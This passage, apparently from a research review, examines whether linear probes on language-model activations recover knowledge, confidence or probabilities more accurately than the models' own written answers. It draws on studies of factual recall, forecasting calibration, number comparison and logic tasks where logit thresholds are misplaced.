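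Gekhman and colleagues tested three of the many possible external scores. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second is the same probability adjusted for length. For the third, called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability that the model says it is. They also tried asking the model for a confidence between 0 and 1, but dropped this method because it worked poorly in early tests. The study therefore compares the probe with stronger scores than an ordinary stated probability.

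The study used about 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each gave their most likely answer to every question and then 1,000 more at random. Another language model compared these answers with the known one. In 64% of questions, no answer matched the known one exactly, so the researchers added it by hand.

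The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Most were questions the model could answer, chosen to keep the probe from learning to detect familiar questions instead of right answers. That might have happened if the training data had simply been the model's own answers, because the right ones would have come mainly from questions it could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't.

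The table gives one of their examples, from Gemma-2-9B. The question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
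| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

Gemma would write "BMW" about three times in four. The probe ranks both right answers at the top, so its K is 1, which is 60% higher than the 0.625 from P(True). But it gives "Volvo", one of the right answers, a probability of only 0.08. K depends only on how the answers are ranked, so a perfect K doesn't mean that the probe has recovered good probabilities.

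The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

Llama's gap is smaller than Gemma's largely because P(True) works well for Llama, whose other two external scores are much further behind the probe. The difference in gaps therefore doesn't show that Gemma's activations hold more knowledge. In another test, the researchers took the candidate with the highest probe score as the model's answer, with the known answer always among the candidates. This gave a right answer to 34.5% of questions for Llama and 27.6% for Gemma, even though Gemma has the larger gap.

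On 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The most surprising result is that on 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the true answer a probability below 0.01. Luck can't explain much of this, because the published counts imply more than 200 wrong candidates for each question about marriage, and a random score would rarely rank the true answer above all of them.

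A shortcut might explain part of this result. In training, the right answers matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature. A probe could learn to give higher scores to answers that look like dataset entries, which would include the answers added by hand. In the Volvo example, the dataset's wording, "Volvo Buses", scored almost six times as high as "Volvo". One example is weak evidence, but an easy check would be to add wrong answers in the same style, such as the spouse of another person in the dataset.

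Hidden knowledge is also hard to use if the model never writes the correct answer. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had been added to the samples by hand.

### Hidden, or asked for in the wrong way

Whether a model's knowledge counts as hidden depends on how hard researchers have tried to elicit it by ordinary means. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They then scored new answers by how far the activations for those answers pointed along the resulting direction. On multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than picking the answer text the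 model gave the highest probability.

That is a weak baseline, because the model is never shown the options side by side. If it were, it might choose better, and some of the apparent hidden knowledge would be due to a poor way of asking. The paper's later title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, is much less favorable to the idea of hidden knowledge.

The same doubt applies less strongly to the result from Gekhman and colleagues, because P(True) is a better baseline. But P(True) also scores one answer at a time, and in the Volvo example it gave 0.980 to both Volvo Buses and BMW Group. The model might have chosen correctly if it had seen the two together, though showing it all 200 or more candidates at once would be less practical.

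Some of the same researchers have since moved towards this explanation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using activations. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the text that precedes it in the original article. It counts the fact as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, if the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, one question can ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse question can ask which band played its first gig there.

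The frontier models GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) similarly found that reasoning produced correct answers that were otherwise practically unreachable, even for simple questions that don't need step-by-step work.

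There is good evidence that a quick answer leaves out much of what a model has stored, but less evidence that reading activations is the only or best way to recover it. In the dice study, too, letting Gemma reason improved its probabilities more than reading its final layer did.

### Forecasts and how likely they are to be right

Forecasting requires a real probability, unlike recalling a fact, which a model has either stored or not. Sarfati and colleagues, from the companies Goodfire and Eternis, studied an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model that Eternis had trained from Qwen3-8B. It forecasts short answers to open-ended questions, such as which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence (Westminster Magistrates' Court). Most prompts include news articles. The model reasons, names an answer and states the probability that its answer is correct.

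The prompt also explains how the model will be scored. If it states p, it gets −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. Suppose its answer has a chance q of being right. The expected score is then

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)(1 + p²),

whose slope with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the score is highest when p equals q. The rule gives the model no reason to exaggerate. Its average stated confidence was nevertheless about 50%, while about 37% of its answers were right.

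The probes predict whether the model's answer will prove correct. On a yes-no question, this would also give the probability of the event, but on an open-ended question it gives only the probability that the model's own answer is right. If the model names the wrong court and the probe gives that answer a probability of 0.1, the low probability is a useful warning that the forecast is bad, but it doesn't identify the right court.

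A forecast comes with hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the researchers needed a way to combine their activations, which they call pooling. Mean pooling takes the average. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns. Covariance pooling first passes each activation x through two learned matrices, L and R, that reduce it to a few numbers each. It then averages the products of those numbers over the N tokens:

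(1/N) Σ (Lᵀx)(Rᵀx)ᵀ.

This lets the probe use pairs of features that tend to be high at the same tokens, which a plain average can't show. A linear readout turns the pooled numbers into a single score. (Sarfati and colleagues also use such probes to test whether the model's written reasoning reflects the evidence behind its forecast.)

They tried the three kinds of pooling at 36 layers and seven points in the reasoning, 756 combinations in all, and chose covariance pooling at layer 21 at the end of the reasoning. They seem to have chosen it by its scores on the test questions, which would inflate the probe's results somewhat. Even so, the probe only matched the stated confidence at ranking, though it was better calibrated, with an ECE about half as large.

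For this model, then, the probe corrected the scale of the stated probabilities but did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. A lookup table built from past forecasts could make much the same correction without access to the model's internals. It would remove much of the error by replacing each stated probability with the share of forecasts at that probability that proved right, so that 0.93 became 0.70 and 0.75 became 0.44. Like the probe, the table would need known outcomes.

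Platt scaling is a standard version of this correction. It takes a score s and fits two numbers, a and b, to past outcomes, so that 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b))) matches how often the answers were right. If a is positive, the order of the cases stays the same. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) applied Platt scaling to confidence scores from probes and from the model's outputs. Before the correction, the probes matched or beat the output signals. Afterwards, the output signals generally had lower ECE, though a linear probe still had the best Brier score, at 0.184 against 0.187 for the best output signal. Comparing a trained probe with raw stated numbers therefore overstates what the activations add.

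### Models without forecasting training

The results for two general-purpose models are better evidence for the view. Sarfati and colleagues left GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air unchanged and trained probes on 11,835 of each model's attempts at forecasting questions. They used separate validation questions to choose the probes and tested them on 2,960 further attempts.

| | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
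|---|---|---|
| AUROC, probe | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| AUROC, stated | 0.669 | 0.691 |
| ECE, probe | 0.054 | 0.102 |
| ECE, stated | 0.287 | 0.255 |
| AUROC difference after removing leaks (95% interval) | 0.055 (−0.006 to 0.111) | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.149) |

The probes also ranked better here, by 0.09 to 0.10 AUROC. But they read the model's reasoning, which sometimes contains a draft of the answer or a probability, and a probe might pick that up. The last row of the table leaves out such cases. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 attempts remain and the probe still ranks better. For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 remain and the interval just includes zero, so its ranking gain is uncertain. Relabelling the stated numbers in the same order leaves their AUROC unchanged, so no lookup table could produce GLM-4.5-Air's gain.

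*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a probe beat stated confidence on factual questions by every measure, including ranking. On one set of difficult questions, a Qwen model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661, an average gap of about 66 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The probe was trained on a single set of trivia questions but stayed calibrated on three other factual sets. On mathematics problems, its ranking was still good but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. This fits the idea that a probe's ranking comes from the model, while the scale of its probabilities comes largely from the training labels.

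### Knowing the answer, or knowing that the question is hard

A probe can also rank well without reading anything specific to the model, because some questions are hard for every model. A probe that detects obscure subjects or complicated wording can predict many errors from the question alone.

Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's errors from another model's activations. To predict when Llama would be right, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's activations for the questions and another on Gemma's. Across all the questions, a model's own activations generally gave little or no advantage. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so a sign that Gemma would succeed was usually also a sign that Llama would.

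They then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but they had no advantage on mathematics. Models seem to hold some information about their own memory that another model lacks, but much less than the usual AUROC figures suggest.

This matters for the forecasting probes, which compare answers to different questions. Sarfati and colleagues didn't try to predict a GLM model's errors from another model's activations, so nobody knows how much of the probes' advantage comes from judging how difficult a question is. The source of the advantage may not matter to someone who only wants a reliable confidence score, but the claim that a model holds a better estimate than it states is true only if the information is the model's own.

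Gekhman and colleagues largely avoid the problem, because K compares answers to the same question. A sense that the question is hard raises or lowers the scores of all candidate answers together, so it can't rank Volvo Buses above BMW. Their gap is therefore stronger evidence for hidden knowledge than a higher AUROC across questions, though it comes from small models and a single type of task.

### Mathematics

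Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on 3,999 mathematics problems and tested them on 145 harder competition problems, with four attempts at each. The probes read the activation just before the model writes its final answer. They were compared with the best method that doesn't use activations. The candidates included the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and its stated confidence, as well as versions corrected with known outcomes.

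For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe clearly outperformed the model's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.894 against 0.752 and an ECE of 0.083 against 0.270. Another version of the model was trained with DCPO, which rewards correct answers and accurate confidence separately. The probe still ranked better on this version, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865, but stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.125 against 0.143. On easier problems resembling the training set, the DCPO version's stated confidence could also beat the probe on ECE.

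Training cut the probe's lead in ranking by more than half, from about 0.14 to 0.06. The forecasting results fit this pattern, since the model trained for forecasting ranked its answers as well as the probe did, while the two GLM models did not. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ, but it suggests that reporting confidence is partly a skill that training can improve, and that the size of the probe's lead depends on training as well as on what the model knows.

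The results also depend on when researchers read the activations. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes beat stated confidence in three domains. At most layers, the probes were better calibrated on activations from after the model had solved the problem than on those from before. Solving the problem seems to make information about correctness easier to read. In forecasting, by contrast, a probe at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76, and a long chain of reasoning added little.

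### Confident errors

If models usually held the right answer but failed to report it, they should often hold it even when they confidently state a wrong one. Sarfati and colleagues looked for this in a forecasting model with 32 billion parameters. They inserted an empty reasoning section into the model's reply to make it answer immediately, then compared that answer with the one it gave after reasoning normally.

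On the main test questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common reasoned answer 67% of the time. Reasoning hardly changed stated confidence (the rank correlation between confidence with and without it was 0.90) and raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and led to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In most of these cases, the right answer was missing from the model's list of likely answers. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that confident errors of this kind are "genuine ignorance".

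That conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because an answer missing from the outputs may still be present in the activations. Gekhman and colleagues found right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples but that a probe could still pick out. With forecasts, though, it is more likely that the model lacks the answer, since the result of next month's election can't be in its training data the way a book's author can. The 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't. Researchers could settle the question by adding the true outcome to the list of candidates, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and checking where a probe ranks it.

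Probes can also assign high probability to a false answer when the model does. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared true answers with false ones that come from strong associations, such as giving the city where a singer became famous as her birthplace. The same model components were important for producing both kinds of answer. The paper concludes that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. A probe would then detect guesses well but do poorly on errors that the model has learned as facts. For those errors, what the model has learned limits what the probe can recover.

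### Comparing numbers

The largest gap between probe readings and written answers comes from a simpler task. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained linear probes to predict the correct answer from the activation at the question's last token. The table gives the accuracy of the written answers and of the best probe for seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

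| Model | Written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

Some of these models do no better than chance (50%) when asked which of two numbers is larger, yet a probe can identify the larger number from their activations almost perfectly. The probe can't get the answer for each new pair from its training labels, and its accuracy is low in the early layers and rises above 95% in the later ones. The models therefore seem to compute the comparison across their layers.

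Some of the failure comes from the prompt. The models saw one worked example before they answered, while the probes used a prompt without one. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, regardless of the numbers, and Yuchi and colleagues think they were superficially imitating the example. More examples improved the answers. Training the models further on the task (fine-tuning) raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. This suggests that much of the problem was in turning the comparison into an answer, although fine-tuning could also have improved the comparison itself.

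Yuchi and colleagues report that models with weaker probes also give worse answers, which would support the first view as well as the second. Their table doesn't show this clearly, because the correlation between its two columns across the seven models is only about 0.45, which could easily be chance. Llama-2 has one of the best probes and nearly the worst answers. The strong relationship they found is with the average performance of probes in the first three layers, where accuracy is still low. They speculate that good information in the last layers arrives too late to affect the answer. This is plausible, but it means the relationship concerns how well a model represents numbers in its early layers, and is little evidence about the best reading available from any layer.

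A second experiment tested the connection more directly by fine-tuning the models again, this time also rewarding activations from which a probe could read the comparison. Average written accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.8%. Five models gained between 2.5 and 11 points, Llama-2 hardly changed and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. Better internal representations therefore usually led to better answers, at least when the models were trained on both.

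The questions were all synthetic, followed one template, and had definite answers. Comparing two numbers is also much easier than calculating the chance that six dice add up to more than 20. A model may reliably make the comparison internally without ever calculating the probability.

### Where this leaves the first view

These findings count heavily against the strong form of the first view, that a recovered probability can never be better than the model's own report. Mistral's written comparisons were no better than guessing, while a linear probe on its activations was right 96% of the time. GLM-4.5-Air's activations gave a better ranking of its forecasts than its stated confidence did, even after the researchers removed the obvious leaks.

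The weaker form of the view still holds, because a probability read from a model's internals can be more accurate than the one it states even if both depend on what the model knows. For example, one model's reading might be right 90% of the time and its answers 70%, while a weaker model's figures are 75% and 60%. Reading the internals helps with both models, but the better model still gives the better reading. The forecaster with 8 billion parameters showed a somewhat similar pattern when the questions changed. On questions from Al Jazeera, whose themes and format differed from its training set, the probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.140 and that of the stated confidence rose from 0.093 to 0.178. The probe was still better calibrated than the stated confidence on these questions, but less well calibrated than the stated confidence had been on familiar ones.

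The evidence for the two views also comes from different tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried to recover the chance of an event and found that readings from Gemma's last layer were about as accurate as its stated probabilities. The clearest gains in this section come from recognising a fact, comparing two numbers or predicting whether an answer is right. These gains don't show that a model that states the wrong odds for a dice roll represents the correct odds internally. The best hint of that is still the reading from Gemma's layer 37, but the researchers could identify it only because they already knew the true chances.

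Most of the large gains from using activations were measured against the estimate the model wrote. When researchers instead compared activations with a well-chosen output score, such as P(True) or a corrected confidence, the gain usually shrank and sometimes disappeared. The scores a model assigns to its possible answers just before it writes one may therefore already contain much of the information a probe finds.

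## The view that most of the difference arises at the output step

The third view is that most of the difference between internal readings and written answers arises when the model turns its internal judgment into words, so a model can answer badly even when that judgment is good. If this view is right, much of what looks like hidden knowledge is already present in the model's scores for the possible answers, and a small correction to those scores would recover it without a probe. Villuri and colleagues make the most detailed case for it, starting with a small model that answers YES to everything.

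### Moving the cut-off

The researchers took 30 argument structures from an existing collection, each written out on 20 topics, which gave 600 sets of premises, each with a conclusion that follows. For each set, they added a second conclusion that differs from the first by one edit and doesn't follow. In 527 cases the edit reverses the meaning, usually by adding or removing a negation. In the other 73 it swaps names or parts of the sentence, for example changing which of two programs has passed its tests. The prompt gives the premises and one conclusion, and the model must answer in one word whether the conclusion follows.

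Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, but its logit margin had an AUROC of 0.887, and a linear probe on layer 18 reached 0.964. The probe was right 89.8% of the time on argument structures not in its training data.

The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and the best cut-off was 2.93. If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, they look roughly like this, with each x standing for 2% of the conclusions in its column:

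```
margin       invalid              valid
below 0                                                 (model's cut-off: 0)
0.0 to 1.5   x
1.5 to 2.0   xxxxxx
2.0 to 2.5   xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx    xx
2.5 to 3.0   xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx   xxxxxxxxxx            (best cut-off: 2.93)
3.0 to 3.5   xxxxxxx              xxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxxx
3.5 to 4.0   x                    xxxxxxxxxxxxxx
4.0 to 4.5                        xxxx
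```

Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.93 raises accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues set the cut-off on some structures and tested it on others, as they did with the probe.

No single cut-off could do much better. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages are d standard deviations apart,

AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and best accuracy = Φ(d/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations above its average. The measured separation of 1.72 gives an AUROC of 0.89 and a best accuracy of 0.81.

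The correction doesn't need labelled answers. Placing the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81.0%, although this requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect, bringing the average margin almost exactly to zero and raising accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. So the examples seem to have mainly corrected the model's tendency to answer YES and taught it little logic. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any cut-off could achieve, so reasoning probably improved the judgment itself.

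### What a one-word answer can carry

In a forced choice between YES and NO, the final activation determines the margin and the margin determines the answer, but neither step can be reversed. The answer therefore can't contain more information about validity than the margin, and the margin can't contain more than the activation. An answer carries at most 1 bit, and none if the model always answers YES. At 81% accuracy, with errors spread evenly, each answer would carry about 0.3 bits.

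This comparison assumes each quantity is used as well as possible, so a poorly trained probe could still do worse than the margin. It also applies only to a single forced answer given without prior written reasoning.

Villuri and colleagues use the argument to separate three explanations for answers that are no better than chance.

| Explanation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe | What would help |
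|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Moving the cut-off |
| Signal missed by the output direction | Near 0.5 | High | Using the activations |
| Nothing there to read | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A better model, or reasoning |

"Nothing there" means nothing that a linear probe can find. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model. For the 0.6B model, the wrong threshold causes most of the shortfall, but the probe scores 0.076 higher than the margin, so the output direction also misses some of the signal.

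*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case of a missed signal. Its prompts assign a word to each of two keys, with hundreds of tokens of filler after each assignment, and then ask for the first key's word. Models often gave the wrong word. When Qwen2.5-3B made this error, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The output matrix also applies a linear map to the final layer, so the right word was available there, but the model's own output weights failed to pick it out. In one test, restating the right assignment near the question raised accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400, but this result is less informative because the restatement also makes the task much easier.

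### How common threshold errors are

Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had their ordinary meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved further from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93). This is partly arithmetic, because a cut-off outside all the margins always gives 50% accuracy. Rewording changed the ranking much less than the accuracy, and this result is more informative. Phi-3.5-mini's AUROC, for example, stayed between 0.954 and 0.968.

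The other 30 combinations used arbitrary letters, such as B for valid and A for invalid, and the threshold explanation failed for these. With one ordering, the 4B model's margins had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning they ranked nearly every pair backwards. This resembles the upside-down dice readings, and moving the cut-off can't correct it.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) provides independent evidence from 12 models. The method calculates the average log probability of each possible answer over 100 questions, on which each answer is correct equally often, and subtracts that average from the model's score for the answer. With two answers, this is equivalent to moving the threshold. On yes-no reading questions, the correction raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%, but that of the version trained to follow instructions only from 86.6% to 88.7%. The apparent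 benefit of instruction training on these questions therefore fell from almost 28 points to less than 1.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, the correction changed the accuracy of both versions by less than 1 point. It also has to be recalculated for each use. When it was applied to a different prompt or model, it kept most of its benefit only about 10% of the time. Villuri and colleagues likewise found that a cut-off chosen for one wording gave accuracy between 63% and 83% on other wordings.

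Newer models still favour particular answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions whose right answer is Yes and its accuracy on those whose right answer is No, so a model that always says Yes scores zero. Only nine models beat chance. A low score could result from a bad threshold for answering Yes or from not understanding "probably", and accuracy alone can't separate the two. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias* also found widespread effects of answer format in ten frontier models' moral judgments.

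Across 1.35 million trials, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) traced the largest apparent biases almost entirely to the form of the answer, such as the word used or its position, rather than to the moral verdict.

### Larger models

The table shows how three sizes of Qwen3 did on the same 1,200 conclusions.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
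| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with adjusted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC, margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model scores lower than the 4B model when it can reply freely because 113 of its replies contain neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues count these as wrong. It was right in 93.7% of the rest, so its lower score does not mean that it is worse at logic.

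The probe's lead almost disappears at 8B, but both AUROCs are close to 1 by that size, which leaves little room for a lead. At 0.6B, the margin misorders 11.3% of pairs and the probe 3.6%. At 8B, the figures are 2.0% and 1.1%, so the probe still misorders only about half as many pairs. The 95% interval for its AUROC lead at 8B runs from about 0 to 0.019, so even this advantage is uncertain.

The gain for the larger models is small. The 4B model got 82 conclusions wrong, and the probe was right on about 52 (63%) of them. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it also got about 30 wrong that the model had got right.

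The bias towards YES seems to come from the initial training of small models, although later training may change it. Before the models were trained to give answers that people like, the 0.6B model's margins already averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero, while the 4B model's were close to zero.

### Mazes, and the limit set by competence

A second task tests what happens when a model can't work out the answer. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two up, and proposes a final position. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

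The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so there was almost no signal to recover. On paths of two or three moves, it was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe.

This supports the weaker form of the first view, that recovery depends on what the model can work out, but it also shows that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it can work out. The 0.6B model's accuracy was 50% on the logic questions, the short paths and the long paths, while the probe's AUROC was 0.96, 0.70 and 0.58, respectively. The model's competence at judging therefore didn't limit recovery here if it means the quality of the model's own answers, but it did if it means what the model computes internally. The second definition makes the claim circular unless researchers can measure competence without the probe. Path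 length is a reasonable substitute because longer paths make the problem harder in a known way.

The short paths also count against the view that the threshold explains most of the difference. Under the bell-curve formula, the best threshold on the margin would give about 56% accuracy, compared with 65% for the probe. The signal is weak, and much of it lies outside the output direction. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better on the maze task. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and moving the threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

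### False signs of hidden knowledge

A probe can seem to detect a model's knowledge of an answer when it is only detecting visible features of the text. Villuri and colleagues found this when they had models write the conclusions themselves. They trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether each conclusion was right, and compared them with a simple predictor that used ten visible features, such as length and whether the sentence was complete. With careful labels from two language-model judges, the simple predictor reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the errors could be spotted from the text alone.

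Poor labels can also make a probe that detects wording appear to detect correctness, even on new argument structures. The researchers first marked a conclusion as right if it shared enough keywords with the correct one, a standard that depends partly on wording. When the judges relabelled the answers, the share marked right fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best.

Other studies have had similar trouble. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse than a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs, and the stored labels marked some correct answers as wrong. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 ways of detecting false answers. On HaluEval, a popular test set, comparing the text of the answers without using a model gave an AUROC of 0.98. One probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the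 model wrote its own answers.

Their results also include evidence against the third view. The best supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.91 on another test set, HaluBench, while P(True), the model's own probability that an answer is correct, reached only 0.60. Text similarity scored 0.77 in the main results, although a figure in the same paper shows about 0.50. Either way, the probes picked up information that P(True) missed.

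The logic test also has a weakness, because a probe given only the conclusions, without the premises, still reached an AUROC of 0.817. Invalid conclusions often just sounded less plausible. This probe reached 0.933 on negated sentences, but only 0.592 when an edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words. A probe that had the premises reached 0.915 on those swaps. The model does check some conclusions against their premises, but less well than the headline AUROC of 0.964 suggests.

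### Where a threshold isn't enough

The factual-recall study is a harder problem for the threshold explanation, because Gekhman and colleagues' probe also beat P(True), an output score much like the margin. P(True) applies softmax to the model's scores for two letters, one meaning correct and the other incorrect. Adding the same constant to every answer's score wouldn't change the order of the answers to a question, so a bad threshold can't explain the gap. The output direction may miss part of the signal, or the probe may have learned a shortcut.

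Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, also argue that the problem goes beyond the threshold. They trained one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the first probe was than the model's own choices.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
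|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | +9.3 | +29.3 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics) | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats and used the one that spread the model's choices most evenly across the options. A bias toward one option, such as A, therefore can't explain most of the gap.

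But a model can also be biased against an answer because of the answer's content, regardless of its position in the list. In about half the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose this option 13 to 27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38 to 51% of the time. A probe trained on right answers would quickly learn to choose it more often. Some of the BBQ gap may therefore be a threshold error after all, caused by a general bias against answering "unknown".

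The TruthfulQA gap is also hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Park and colleagues' probes scored 80.1% and 76.3% on their four-option version, so the probes may have learned what right answers tend to look like.

Park and colleagues then changed the activations so that the model's predicted choice moved towards the option favoured by the first probe. This raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. The experiment shows that these activations affect the answer. It does not show that the knowledge came from the model, because the change inserts the output of a probe trained on right answers. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without a list of options, the same method raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

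### From yes or no to a probability

Ranking valid conclusions above invalid ones doesn't show that a model's margin would give the right probability for an uncertain event, such as 1/6 for rolling a 5 with a fair die. A conclusion either follows from its premises or doesn't, so the ranking doesn't test intermediate probabilities.

Correcting the probabilities takes more than moving the cut-off. Suppose the 0.6B model gives a conclusion a margin of 3.4, which softmax turns into a 97% probability of YES. Subtracting the offset of 2.93 reduces this to 62%, but under the bell curves above, the chance that the conclusion is valid is about 84%. The margins are too close together as well as too high, so a calibrated probability needs a scale factor as well as an offset, as in Platt scaling. The offset alone was enough to repair the answers because stretching the margins doesn't affect yes-no accuracy.

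Asking a model both a question and its opposite could remove the offset without any known answers. Suppose a model's margin for a dice event equals the log odds plus 2.93. For rolling a 5, the margin is −1.61 + 2.93 = 1.32, which gives a probability of 0.79. For not rolling a 5, it is 1.61 + 2.93 = 4.54, which gives 0.99. The offset makes these probabilities severely incoherent, since they add up to 1.78 instead of 1. Subtracting the second margin from the first and halving the result gives −1.61, the correct log odds for 1/6. This works only if both questions have the same offset, which is doubtful because changing the wording can change it. The method also doesn't correct any error of scale.

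A written probability can also be too coarse. In *TASR* (2026), which studies when a system should stop searching for more documents, 96.5% of the models' written confidence ratings were 5. After calibration, these ratings had a Brier score of 0.235, barely better than the 0.246 from a forecast with no information about the individual case. The logit margin, which varied much more, scored 0.199. Shifting the written ratings could not distinguish the cases, because almost all of them had the same rating.

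Gemma's dice answers don't show a comparable loss. Its written probabilities were about as accurate as those Zhu and colleagues recovered from its final layer, although their method may have missed information there.

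## Whether the model has one estimate of its own to recover

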